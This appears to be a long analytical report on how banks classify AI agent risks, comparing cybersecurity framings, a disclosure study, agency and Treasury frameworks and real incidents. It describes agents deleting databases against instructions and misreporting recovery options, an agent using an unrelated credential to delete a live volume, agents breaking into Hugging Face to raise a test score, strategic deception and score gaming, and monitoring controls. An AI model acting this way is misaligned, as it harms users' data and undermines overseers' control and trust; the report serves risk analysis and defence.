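According to *New EBA taxonomy could help integrate emerging op risks*, experts expect the flags to help banks track losses from AI. They could, but a bank would have to add its own flag because the EBA's list has none for AI. The EBA also decided against a field for causes because it considered the categories and flags detailed enough to identify the main ones. This reasoning is fairly convincing for a cyber-attack, which has its own flag, but not for the refund agent, because the category and flags that apply to it could also describe a clerk's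 slip in a payment system.

### How AI became a cybersecurity subject

In March 2024, the US Treasury published an early official report on AI in finance, with cybersecurity in its title. The report covered criminals' use of AI and attacks on banks' own AI systems. President Biden's executive order on AI had asked the Treasury for a report on "AI-specific cybersecurity risks", so the cybersecurity framing was set before the Treasury began its analysis.

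US supervisors were still concentrating on attackers two years later. In May 2026, the OCC warned that AI was "significantly transforming" the cyber threats to banks. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that AI makes fraud easier, lets less skilled criminals attack, and increases the speed and scale of attacks. The OCC also listed problems with advanced AI itself, including that it is hard to explain and to validate. Of these, the difficulty of validation is the closest to the problem of a badly chosen goal. The OCC also said in the report that banks might consider using agents more for material financial decisions.

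By autumn the regulators' interest had widened. In October, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *Banks Are Embracing AI* that US and European regulators were scrutinising AI agents as well as cyber safeguards and banks' ability to recover from serious disruption. The OCC's much broader framework for examiners followed in November.

It makes sense to involve security teams because criminals use AI, and these teams already have people on call, incident procedures and a duty to report. Turner's survey suggests that companies have made security chiefs responsible for AI, but it covered only security chiefs. Heads of model risk or compliance might also have said that AI was their responsibility, so the survey does not show that security teams are in sole charge.

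### Three meanings of "AI cyber risk"

People use "AI cyber risk" for three different dangers, which need different controls.

| Meaning | Example at a bank | A control that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks using AI | A criminal clones the finance director's voice and tells a clerk to make a payment | The clerk calls the director back on a known number |
| Attacks on AI | A fraudster hides instructions in an email to the refund agent | A filter screens incoming messages |
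| Harm done by AI | The refund agent refunds every complaint because refunds raise its score | A manager changes the score and checks a sample of refunds |

A bank that owns no AI can suffer the voice fraud. The hidden instructions require an AI system and an attacker, while the bad score requires only an AI system. If a board approves £1 million for "AI cyber risk", the bank could spend all of it on training clerks to recognise cloned voices, and the board might reasonably believe it had also dealt with the refund agent.

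### What 200 large companies say in public

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) measured how often companies mention each of these dangers. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value in December 2025, and 100 drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. In June 2026 they emailed the companies to ask for corrections and additions, and 16 replied.

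The researchers looked for 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. They counted a company as acknowledging a risk if it publicly recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. They searched the documents for 165 terms, such as "prompt injection" and "reward hacking", and extracted 7,085 passages. A language model sorted the passages by risk, and a person then reviewed the evidence for each company and risk.

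Human coders independently judged 500 passages to check the model. The model agreed with the coders on whether a passage acknowledged any risk better than they agreed with one another. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 between the model and different coders, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between pairs of coders. The procedure looks sound, although the lower scores between coders show that it is often unclear whether a company has acknowledged a risk.

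Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the share among the largest 1,000 is 62%. The table gives their results for selected risks. The last column comes from an earlier survey in which 272 experts rated AI risks over three rounds. It shows how likely they thought each risk was to cause severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations took no further measures against AI risks.

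| Risk | Top 100 companies | The 21 finance companies among them | Experts' estimate of severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41% | 48% | 39% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% | 43% | 50% |
| Fraud and scams | 29% | 52% | 36% |
| Loss of privacy | 26% | 29% | 44% |
| Capability and robustness | 18% | 19% | 36% |
| False information | 16% | 19% | 52% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 15% | 10% | 44% |
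| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 0% | 54% |
| AI misalignment | 2% | 0% | 39% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0% | 34% |

The categories "weapons and cyberattacks" and "fraud and scams" cover people who use AI to do harm, and "AI security vulnerabilities" covers attacks on AI systems. "AI misalignment" covers systems that act against human goals or values, and is defined to include reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example when one agent's error spreads to others.

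The figures appear to strongly support the idea that companies see attackers and overlook the AI itself. Of the top 100 companies, 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, 15 acknowledged security vulnerabilities, and only two acknowledged misalignment. The gap is wider in finance, where nine of the 21 companies acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks and none acknowledged misalignment or multi-agent risks. None of the 18 smaller finance companies in the sample acknowledged those last two risks either.

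But discrimination, the most acknowledged risk, does not need an attacker. A lending model can turn down good borrowers because of their race while every security control works. Some companies also acknowledged that AI may be unreliable or give false information. If a bank warned investors that its agents "may make errors", the warning would probably count under capability and robustness, even if the bank had the refund agent in mind. Companies therefore recognise some harm done by AI itself, but they rarely mention systems that competently pursue the wrong goal.

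A likely reason is that discrimination was illegal long before companies used AI, so their lawyers already knew how to describe it. That would also fit the high figure for finance, where regulators have long policed unfair lending.

### Comparing the companies with the experts

About twenty times as many of the top 100 companies acknowledged discrimination as acknowledged misalignment. That difference is harder to defend because the experts thought severe harm almost equally likely from the two, at 39.4% and 39.3% respectively. Across all the risks with usable ratings, Saeri and colleagues found no clear relationship between expected severity and acknowledgement (correlation −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

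Companies did respond somewhat to the dangers of their own sector. Experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk on a five-point scale, and each extra point raised the chance that a top-100 company acknowledged the risk by 7.4 percentage points. Finance is an exception for misalignment and multi-agent risks, the two most relevant here, even though the experts rated it extremely vulnerable to both. The experts also rated the responsibility of companies that deploy AI for multi-agent risks at 4.7 out of 5, but only one of the 96 deployers in the top 100 acknowledged these risks.

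These ratings are judgements, and people who specialise in AI risk may overestimate it. Many of the risks have caused little harm so far, so there is little to check the estimates against. A company that left misalignment out of its annual report may simply have disagreed with the experts.

A company that does not mention a risk may still know about it. Of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI in the top 100, eleven acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, although their own researchers study it. The study also left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers describe how individual models behave. It did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, which were not listed companies when the researchers drew the sample.

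### What the figures cannot tell us about registers

A public document is a poor substitute for a risk register. Companies write annual reports for investors, and lawyers check the wording, while a register is a private tool for managers. A bank could have a detailed row for the refund agent in its register and never publish it, or it could copy a paragraph about misalignment into its annual report and do nothing else. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Commonwealth Bank of Australia sponsored their study and reviewed its design but did not influence the analysis.

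The study also provides no evidence that classifying AI as a cyber risk causes the omissions. The researchers did not record whether a company's security team, risk department or another group managed AI. Companies may leave out misalignment because it is new, because it has not yet cost them much, or because they prefer to disclose risks to their own finances. A useful test would compare whether failures that need no attacker are listed by similar companies that file AI under cybersecurity and by those that file it elsewhere.

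Outsiders also cannot check whether companies choose controls that address the wrong cause. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported at least one measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk it was for. If a bank reports that "humans oversee our AI systems", a reader cannot tell whether those people look for forged instructions, unfair loan decisions or unnecessary refunds.

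## Two AI frameworks from cybersecurity bodies

Organisations that advise companies on AI risk publish their recommendations, so anyone can check what a company following cybersecurity advice on AI would do. Two frameworks from 2026 are useful for this. Six national cyber agencies wrote one for government and industry, and the Cyber Risk Institute, a US industry body, helped write the other for financial firms.

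### Five groups of risk

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, divides the risks of AI agents into five groups and illustrates each with an invented scenario. CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, announced it on 1 May.

| Group | What can go wrong | Scenario | Does an attacker cause the harm? |
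|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its job requires | A criminal takes over a minor tool linked to a procurement agent, then alters contracts and approves payments | Yes |
| Design and configuration | The setup leaves gaps, such as permissions that the system checks only at start-up | A criminal gets in through a scheduling component and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds | Yes |
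| Behaviour | An agent acts unexpectedly, causes harm or becomes exploitable | A malicious insider gets an update agent to wipe the firewall logs | Yes |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents clog the system by replanning the same tasks, pass on invented results, and then pick a malicious or misconfigured tool | Partly |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents together make a mistake over payments, and scattered logs hide which one was at fault | No |

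The agencies want AI security to stay within existing cyber security frameworks because AI faces many of the same threats as other IT. These frameworks offer tested principles, such as limiting access, overlapping defences, monitoring and incident response. The agencies think these principles matter even more for agents, whose autonomy can make ordinary cyber risks worse.

This is a good argument about security, but within one paragraph the agencies move from "AI security" to "AI-related risks", a much larger category that could include the refund agent. Their reasons do not cover that larger category. The refund agent runs on a network like any other software, but the network has nothing to do with why it overpays. The agencies also concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

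### What the guidance covers under behaviour

This guidance covers behavioural failures, so the simplest complaint about cybersecurity, that it leaves them out, is false here. The agencies describe goal misalignment and specification gaming under behaviour risks, and they warn of agents that take a goal to extremes or misread what people want.

The agencies also report that some AI systems have shown a capacity for "strategic deception". An agent might misrepresent what it has done to avoid being shut down, conceal a security flaw it has found, or behave better when it seems to be under evaluation. A bank that copied the guidance's headings into its risk register would have rows for wrong goals and for deception.

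However, in each example the AI's behaviour weakens a security defence, which gives a security team an obvious reason to care. The agent that maximises uptime disables security updates, the deceptive agent hides a vulnerability, and the update agent deletes firewall logs. The refund agent loses the bank money without weakening any defence.

The scenario for behaviour risks is an odd choice for the same reason. It involves an agent that obeys a malicious insider, though the agencies could have used the uptime agent, which needs no attacker. They also treat "rogue agents" as compromised agents, with causes such as stolen credentials, tampering and poisoned data. They include no agent under that heading that goes wrong by itself.

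CISA's announcement is narrower still. It mentions "emergent behaviors" among the risks, but its summary of the advice covers access, identity, oversight, layered defences, threat modelling and monitoring. It does not mention that the guidance covers specification gaming and deception.

### Sorting the recommended practices

The guidance lists 108 recommended practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents, not counting its advice on future risks and an appendix of prerequisites. The table below sorts them by a simple rule.

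- A practice *assumes an attacker* if its only evident job is to stop, detect or prepare for an attack. One example is making an agent prove its identity cryptographically before each privileged call.
- Of the remaining practices, one is *aimed at behaviour* if it tests, trains or steers the agent, or looks for a fault in the agent's goals, reasoning or honesty. Testing for specification gaming is an example.
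- Everything else *works whatever the cause*. This group includes general limits, human approvals, logs and alarms.

| Stage | Assumes an attacker | Works whatever the cause | Aimed at behaviour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| Development | 4 | 15 | 15 | 34 |
| Deployment | 3 | 18 | 2 | 23 |
| Operation | 7 | 23 | 7 | 37 |
| Total | 15 | 67 | 26 | 108 |

Some of these placements are debatable. Five practices in the middle group establish or check an agent's identity, which arguably assumes an attacker. Another six respond to unexpected, anomalous or prohibited behaviour, and could count as aimed at behaviour. Moving all eleven would change the totals to 20, 56 and 32, so more than half of the practices would still work whatever the cause.

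The recommendations focus much less on attackers than the scenarios do. About one in seven recommendations assumes an attacker, and about one in four is aimed at behaviour. Judging the guidance by its scenarios would therefore underestimate its coverage of behaviour.

The weakness is that 15 of the 26 practices aimed at behaviour are in the development stage, which the agencies address mainly to developers and vendors. A bank that buys an agent would concentrate on deployment and operation, where only nine of the 60 practices are aimed at behaviour. But the bank may choose the agent's target itself after the vendor has finished testing, so a vendor could test thoroughly for specification gaming without ever trying the agent with "resolution rate" as its measure of success.

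Several of those nine practices would also miss the refund agent. One is to watch for "goal drift" by comparing an agent's current objectives with an approved baseline, but the bank had approved the resolution rate as the agent's objective. Another is to look for differences between what an agent says it intends and what it does, but the refund agent could truthfully say that it is paying refunds to resolve complaints. The agencies also recommend clear objectives with explicit rules about what not to do, which would help if someone had thought to forbid refunds without evidence.

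Deception is easier to catch with this advice. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs, which would probably expose an agent that claimed to have reconciled an account but never opened it. For the refund agent, the most useful practice is one from the middle group, confirming the critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources. This would work if the bank checked whether each customer was entitled to the money, as well as whether the agent paid the right amount to the right account.

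In their advice on future risks, the agencies recommend a more promising method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, which comes from safety engineering. An analyst starts with the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works back to the actions that could cause them, including actions by components that are working as designed. For the refund agent, the analyst would write down "pays a refund the customer is not entitled to" and ask what could lead to it. The answers would include a fraudulent email and the resolution rate.

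### A framework for financial firms

The US Treasury released the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework and a lexicon of AI terms on 19 February 2026, according to law firm ZwillGen's summary, *U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2026). American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* names the Cyber Risk Institute as a co-author and describes it as a nonprofit coalition of financial institutions and trade associations. The Institute develops standards for managing cybersecurity, technology and AI risks.

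In its press release *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use*, the U.S. Department of the Treasury expects the two documents to speed up AI adoption through "more robust AI cybersecurity" and better operational resilience. The framework is much broader than this description suggests.

The framework adapts NIST's general AI risk framework. Its core is a matrix of 230 control objectives, each describing something a firm should achieve. KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026), by consultants who contributed to the framework, gives the number of objectives under each of NIST's four functions.

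| Function | What it involves | Control objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Setting policies and responsibilities | 81 |
| Map | Working out how the firm uses AI and what could go wrong | 47 |
| Measure | Testing and tracking the risks | 59 |
| Manage | Deciding which risks to treat, and responding to them | 43 |

For each objective, the matrix gives a risk statement and one main principle of trustworthy AI. Security and resilience form one of the seven principles, alongside safety, privacy, fairness, validity and reliability, accountability and transparency, and explainability and interpretability. The refund agent could reasonably come under validity and reliability, or under safety, even if nobody had attacked it. A companion guide adds five sample controls and four examples of evidence for each objective.

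A firm first completes a questionnaire that places it in one of four adoption stages. The number of objectives that apply to it grows from 21 at the first stage to 230 at the last.

| Stage | How the firm uses AI |
|---|---|
| Initial | It does not use AI in critical functions or business decisions |
| Minimal | It uses isolated AI applications for non-critical tasks, without sensitive data or contact with outsiders |
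| Evolving | AI drives some outcomes but no critical business decisions |
| Embedded | AI makes autonomous decisions with sensitive data, and the firm uses it throughout the organisation |

This spares small banks much irrelevant paperwork. But a stage describes the whole firm, and a single agent can be far more autonomous than the rest of the firm's AI. Suppose a small bank's only AI is the refund agent. The agent fits the Embedded stage because it decides on payments by itself and handles customers' data, but it also fits the Minimal stage because it is an isolated application. If the bank places itself at an early stage, it can defer the objectives for later stages, which may include those most relevant to an autonomous system.

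The objectives KPMG and ZwillGen describe are mostly about governance. One is for firms to build the laws, contracts and other rules that apply to AI into their policies and operations. Others are to set up AI-specific monitoring and keep a central inventory of AI systems, including those inside purchased products and those that staff use without approval. Firms should also track measures such as accuracy, data quality and security incidents for AI from other companies. With an inventory, the bank would at least know that the refund agent exists, and good monitoring could reveal its overpayments.

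ZwillGen says the framework responds to concern that traditional risk frameworks do not clearly address newer AI such as agentic systems. Neither ZwillGen nor KPMG describes an objective about an agent's goals, deception or unauthorised actions, but each describes only a handful of the 230 objectives, so this is very weak evidence that the matrix lacks one. The wording of any such objective would also matter, because "prevent unauthorised actions", for example, could refer to an intruder using the agent, the agent exceeding its permissions, or both.

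The framework handles ownership better than the six agencies' guidance does. KPMG says it treats AI as a risk to the whole enterprise, and suggests that a firm begin with a working group of technologists, executives, model risk and legal staff, and the business departments that use AI. That group would include the customer-service department, which can change the refund agent's target.

A cybersecurity body can therefore help produce a framework that is not mainly about attackers. The framework has a practical weakness for agents, though, because it cites SR 11-7, model risk guidance that US regulators replaced two months later with a version that excludes agents.

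### The case for managing AI within cybersecurity

The best argument for the cybersecurity approach is that many of its controls limit damage whatever the cause. The agencies' advice includes least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires), logging, isolation from other systems, and rollback to an earlier state. The table applies these four controls to three behavioural failures at a bank.

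| Control | The agent deletes loan records | The agent reports a check it skipped | The agent refunds every complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Prevents the loss if the agent can archive files but not delete them | Does little, because the agent must be able to write reports | Can cap the amounts, but the agent must be able to pay refunds |
| Logging | Shows which records have gone | Exposes the false report if someone compares it with the log | Records every refund, but does not show who was entitled to one |
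| Isolation | Protects records in other systems | Can stop the agent from altering the log | Protects other systems while the refunds continue |
| Rollback | Restores the records from a copy | Does not carry out the missing check | Restores an earlier version of the agent, which may have the same target |

The cybersecurity approach works very well for the deleted records. The bank can prevent or reverse the deletion without knowing whether the agent misunderstood an instruction, pursued a strange goal or obeyed a criminal, and it can investigate afterwards.

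Most other controls depend on logs. In comments published by the Financial Stability Board, JPMorgan Chase describes being able to see and trace an agent's actions as "foundational to the other preventative controls". Depending on the use, a firm might give each agent its own identifier and record which person, program or other agent started, approved or supervised its work. This record would also help a bank investigate a loss that no attacker caused.

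Financial authorities are proposing similar controls. TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* reports that the Financial Stability Board wants firms to define which actions an agent may never take and which need human approval. The Board also wants firms to test agents' behaviour and limit their access to external environments until they are confident the agents are safe. For larger payments, it wants firms to consider human approval or authorisation by two parties.

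Security teams can also act quickly, because they already have staff, procedures and usually a budget. They could restrict an agent's permissions within a week, while a bank that waits until it has built a separate department for AI behaviour may run its agents for a year with no limits.

The six agencies go further and tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A bank that followed this advice strictly would probably not let an agent pay refunds, so it would avoid the problem without identifying it. But this protects the bank only while it accepts the restriction, and much of the appeal of agents comes from giving them more valuable work.

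### A wrong goal within permitted access

Access controls govern what an agent can do but cannot show that it is using its permissions for the wrong purpose. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can act unexpectedly and create weaknesses that are hard to spot in real time. These problems can grow if the agent keeps working.

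Suppose a bank normally pays £20,000 a day in refunds. It requires a second approval for any refund above £500 and caps the daily total at £30,000 to allow for busy days. The refund agent starts adding £10,000 of unjustified refunds a day, each about £40. After 30 days the bank has lost £300,000, although no refund needed a second approval and the daily total never exceeded the cap.

The cap was still useful, because the loss could have been much larger without it, but it gave the bank no reason to examine the agent's target. Lowering the cap to £25,000 would halve the unjustified refunds on a normal day and delay legitimate ones on a busy day, but the agent would still have the same incentive to overpay.

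An alarm for unusual behaviour might detect the increase. The agencies recommend comparing agents with a baseline of their normal behaviour, which works well when an agent changes suddenly. But if the refund agent has overpaid since its first day, the baseline includes the overpayments. The security team would see a familiar agent using its own credentials to make payments of an ordinary size.

The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) is mainly about cyber resilience and treats existing cybersecurity frameworks as still relevant, but it discusses an agent's "intended authority" alongside its capability and access. This suggests a useful distinction between what an agent can do and what it is meant to do. The refund agent is capable of paying any customer and has access to the payment system. The bank intended it to pay only customers with a valid claim, but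 no setting in the payment system reflects that intention.

Someone has to compare the refunds with the complaints behind them, which requires knowing the bank's products and its promises to customers. A customer-service manager already knows these, while a security analyst would have to learn them. The security team can reasonably own the agent's permissions and logs, while customer service owns the agent's target and checks a sample of its decisions. The agencies tell organisations to define who owns the risks of their agents, but do not say that the person who sets an agent's target should be one of the owners. If the register names only the chief information security officer, the customer-service manager may never be asked to check the refunds.

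## AI agents that caused damage with valid access

The refund agent is hypothetical, but people have lost real data and money to agents that used access their owners had given them. The best-documented cases involve coding agents, which write software and can also change the systems it runs on. No outsider attacked in any of those cases, but people dispute whether the fault lay with the agent or with whoever set its permissions.

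### Replit: a deletion during a freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent made by Replit, a platform for building software. He had worked with it for nine days on a web app built around a database of business contacts, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent could change both the code and the live database.

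Fortune (2025) reported that the project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems. The agent still deleted the database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) says Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission.

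When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission but wrongly told him that a rollback to an earlier version would not work. He recovered the data anyway, and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. A more trusting user might have given up on data that still existed. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described the rollback feature, so Lemkin could have checked.

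The admission is also poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a plausible apology without any record of what led to the deletion. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying that it had "panicked" and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". A bank that copied those words into the cause field of its risk register would have learned little about the cause, just as Société Générale's staff learned little from Kerviel's explanations.

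Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Fortune lists the company's remedies as separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Separate databases would have saved Lemkin's records. The planning mode addresses the cause more directly, because it prevents the agent from making changes during a freeze instead of only telling it not to.

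### Amazon and the meaning of "user error"

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, was down for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China. The outage is listed as *Incident 1442* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Engineers had reportedly allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment.

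Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions), which could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that the newspaper's report of a second incident was false. Amazon also objected to the word "outage", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

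Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved, but called its involvement a "coincidence", according to Gizmodo. Gizmodo responds that an agent made this error, even though a person could have made the same one.

The misconfigured role explains why Kiro could delete the environment. If the Financial Times is right, it does not explain why Kiro treated deletion as a sensible way to do the job. Amazon's argument would be strongest if an engineer with the same permissions would probably have done the same thing. But according to a report collected by the AI Incident Database, an engineer would normally have needed a colleague's approval to change a live system, and Kiro's changes did not trigger this requirement.

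TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports an Amazon spokesperson as saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure which actions it can take. This supports Amazon's position, because it implies that a person either approved the change or had switched off the authorisation requirement.

Amazon's main published remedy, mandatory peer review for access to live systems, works whether the event was a user error or an AI failure, because a reviewer can stop a bad decision by either a person or an agent. The label matters more for what the company learns. If Amazon files the event under user error, it will teach engineers about permissions, and its count of AI failures will stay at zero. Amazon has a commercial reason to prefer that label because Kiro is its own product, while the newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

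### GPT-5.6 and a risk that already had a category

OpenAI released its model GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, and within days users complained of missing data. A software engineer, Bruno Lemos, asked it to generate sample data for tests on his own computer. According to the AI Incident Database's *Bruno Lemos*, the model ran the project's tests and then a cleanup step, which emptied his live database because the address listed for the test database led to the live one. This time the agent's own report was accurate. It included the words "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests", according to a screenshot described in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

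The investor Matt Shumer lost almost all the files on his Mac. He acknowledged using full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the computer. Another developer, Joey Kudish, also lost files but had backups.

OpenAI investigated a handful of file deletions. According to its explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), they happened most often when users had turned on full access without automatic review or a sandbox (an isolated space that limits what a program can reach). The model would try to set up a temporary folder and then, by "an honest mistake", delete the user's home folder instead. This explanation fits Shumer's loss much better than Lemos's, where an ordinary cleanup ran in the wrong place because the project contained a wrong address.

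OpenAI had anticipated this kind of behaviour before the release, but users still lost their files. nocode.tech's *Vibe Coding* reports that the system card, the document in which a developer describes how a model behaved in testing, classed it as "Severity 3" misalignment. That level covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. The failure can be both "misalignment" and an "honest mistake", because the definition depends on the user's objection and not on anything like intent.

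### Money: a crypto wallet and customers' bank accounts

The developer Nik Pash built Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet. On 22 February 2026 it tried to make a small donation to a stranger on the social network X. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026) says it sent 52.4 million of its tokens instead of 52,439, a thousandfold error, and estimates the loss at nearly half a million dollars. SetMyClaw's *An AI Agent Just Sent $250K to a Stranger on X* puts the loss at $250,000. Such transfers are irreversible, so only the recipient could return the money.

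Both accounts are secondary, and they also disagree about the cause. BlockEden.xyz blames a decimal error. Pash blamed a crash that wiped the agent's memory, including its record of holding a large allocation of tokens. He denied that the stranger had tricked it with a cleverly worded message. Each explanation would require a different fix: a check on units, a fresh reading of the balance after every restart, or a filter on incoming messages. A cap on each transfer would have limited the loss in all three cases. A bank would probably have filed such a loss under execution, delivery and process management. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) reports that private users are responsible for a trading bot's mistakes.

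Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for the news site Axios, that major US banks had detected other companies' AI agents inside customers' accounts. The customers had usually given the agents their login details and so considered the access valid, although most banks require people to log in themselves. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions.

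The evidence here is thin. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* also covers the activity, but Mills relies mostly on unnamed sources and gives no figure for losses, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. One bank executive said their bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had got into the account on its own. This is plausible, since both would appear in the login records as a correct password.

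### What a security team would have seen

The logs in the other cases would probably have looked as ordinary. At Replit, the agent deleted records through its normal connection to the database. At Amazon, the agent used a valid role to remove an environment, and the first alarm would have been for the service outage. Lemos's agent ran a routine cleanup with working credentials, and Lobstar Wilde made a payment from its own wallet. None of these actions would have set off alarms for failed logins or malicious software.

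An alarm for mass deletion on a live system would have gone off no matter who ordered the deletion, but only after the data was lost. To prevent the loss, the system would have had to hold the deletion until someone approved it.

Suppliers and users each owned part of the risk. Lemkin could have read the documentation, but only Replit could separate the databases for all its customers. Similarly, Lemos could correct the address in his project, but only OpenAI could train the model to check where an address leads before deleting anything.

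Organisations differ in whether they class these events as AI incidents. The AI Incident Database has entries for the Replit, Amazon and Lemos cases, and its Amazon entry gives both accounts. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) also classes the deletions as an AI incident. Amazon says it reviews every such event through its own error-correction process, whatever the effect on customers, so it did count the interruption, but under a category that does not mention the agent.

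An event can be both a security intrusion and a behavioural failure of AI agents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials by "an autonomous AI agent system". The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. According to Mills (2026), in an earlier *Scoop*, hundreds of them had coordinated to break into the company to score better on a cybersecurity test.

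Unlike in the other cases, the access here was not valid, but the case clearly shows that the right category depends on whose register it is. The incident was an attack on Hugging Face and, for OpenAI, specification gaming by its own system. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the AI angle "doesn't change the fix", which is still least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring. That is sound advice for Hugging Face, which cannot retrain another company's agents. OpenAI needs containment too, but it also has to ask why its agents pursued the score this way.

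### What tighter access would have changed

Tighter access would have prevented or reduced the harm in every case where the loss is known.

| Incident | Limit that would have helped | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent can reach only a development copy of the database | It ignores another instruction, or gives false advice about recovery |
| Amazon | A narrower role, or a second person's approval | It proposes another drastic repair, and a busy reviewer approves it |
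| Lemos's database | Credentials that work only on a test database | It runs a destructive step on something else without checking what it is |
| Shumer's files | A sandbox | It deletes the wrong files inside the sandbox |
| Lobstar Wilde | A cap on each transfer | It makes many smaller payments while wrong about its balance |
| Customers' bank accounts | Read-only access | It misreads the account, and the customer acts on what it reports |

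The remaining risk from the coding agents is mostly tolerable. Losing a test database sets work back by an afternoon. Amazon's "user error" label is therefore a reasonable guide to what to fix first, even if it doesn't fully explain the cause.

The wallet case is less reassuring. With a cap of $100 per transfer, the agent would have needed 2,500 mistaken payments to lose $250,000. A person checking the payments would have had time to notice, but the agent would still have been wrong about how much it owned.

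Permissions can also be wider than their owner realises. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* describes an agent at PocketOS that was working in a test environment when its credentials failed. It found another credential in an unrelated file and, without asking for help, used it to delete a live storage volume. The company had created that credential to manage web domains, but the supplier's system gave every such credential full permissions. A narrower credential would have prevented this deletion, but the agent could still have tried to work around other obstacles when it should have stopped and asked.

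Banks have responded to the year's incidents mainly by restricting access. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reports that several large and mid-sized US banks are separating their own agents from critical systems, narrowing their credentials and limiting how long they can run. The Hugging Face break-in prompted much of this, so the banks had escaping agents in mind. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which retells the Reuters report, adds that such incidents had not yet affected any bank, and that banks now treat agents more like employees, with defined permissions and limits.

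Kerviel was an employee with defined permissions and limits. Keeping activity records where agents cannot alter them, another measure on the banks' list, is more useful against an agent like him. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist formerly at the OCC, also told Reuters that banks are focusing more on monitoring agents after deployment, because agents can behave in ways that did not appear in testing.

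### Which incidents become public

These cases are not enough to estimate how often each kind of failure happens. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security, and its count of published cases excludes failures nobody noticed and the times agents worked properly. Mills's September article reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, many of them not yet public and most with no known harm. The rate may still be low, because the companies run at least hundreds of thousands of tests.

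The cases that become public tend to be sudden and obvious. A user whose database has vanished knows the same day and can post a screenshot, but a bank may not notice that its agent is steadily overpaying refunds, and it has good reasons to keep quiet if it does. Public cases may therefore make access controls look more effective than they are, since deletions and oversized transfers are the failures those controls handle best.

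## Experiments on misgeneralised goals and deception

Experiments can reveal less noticeable failures than public incidents do, because the researchers set the goal and can check whether the agent pursued it. For each experiment, we can also ask what a security log would have recorded. These logs typically cover logins, commands, file changes and network connections, so they are good evidence of what an agent did and with what access, but poor evidence of why it did it.

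### A coin that was always at the end of the level

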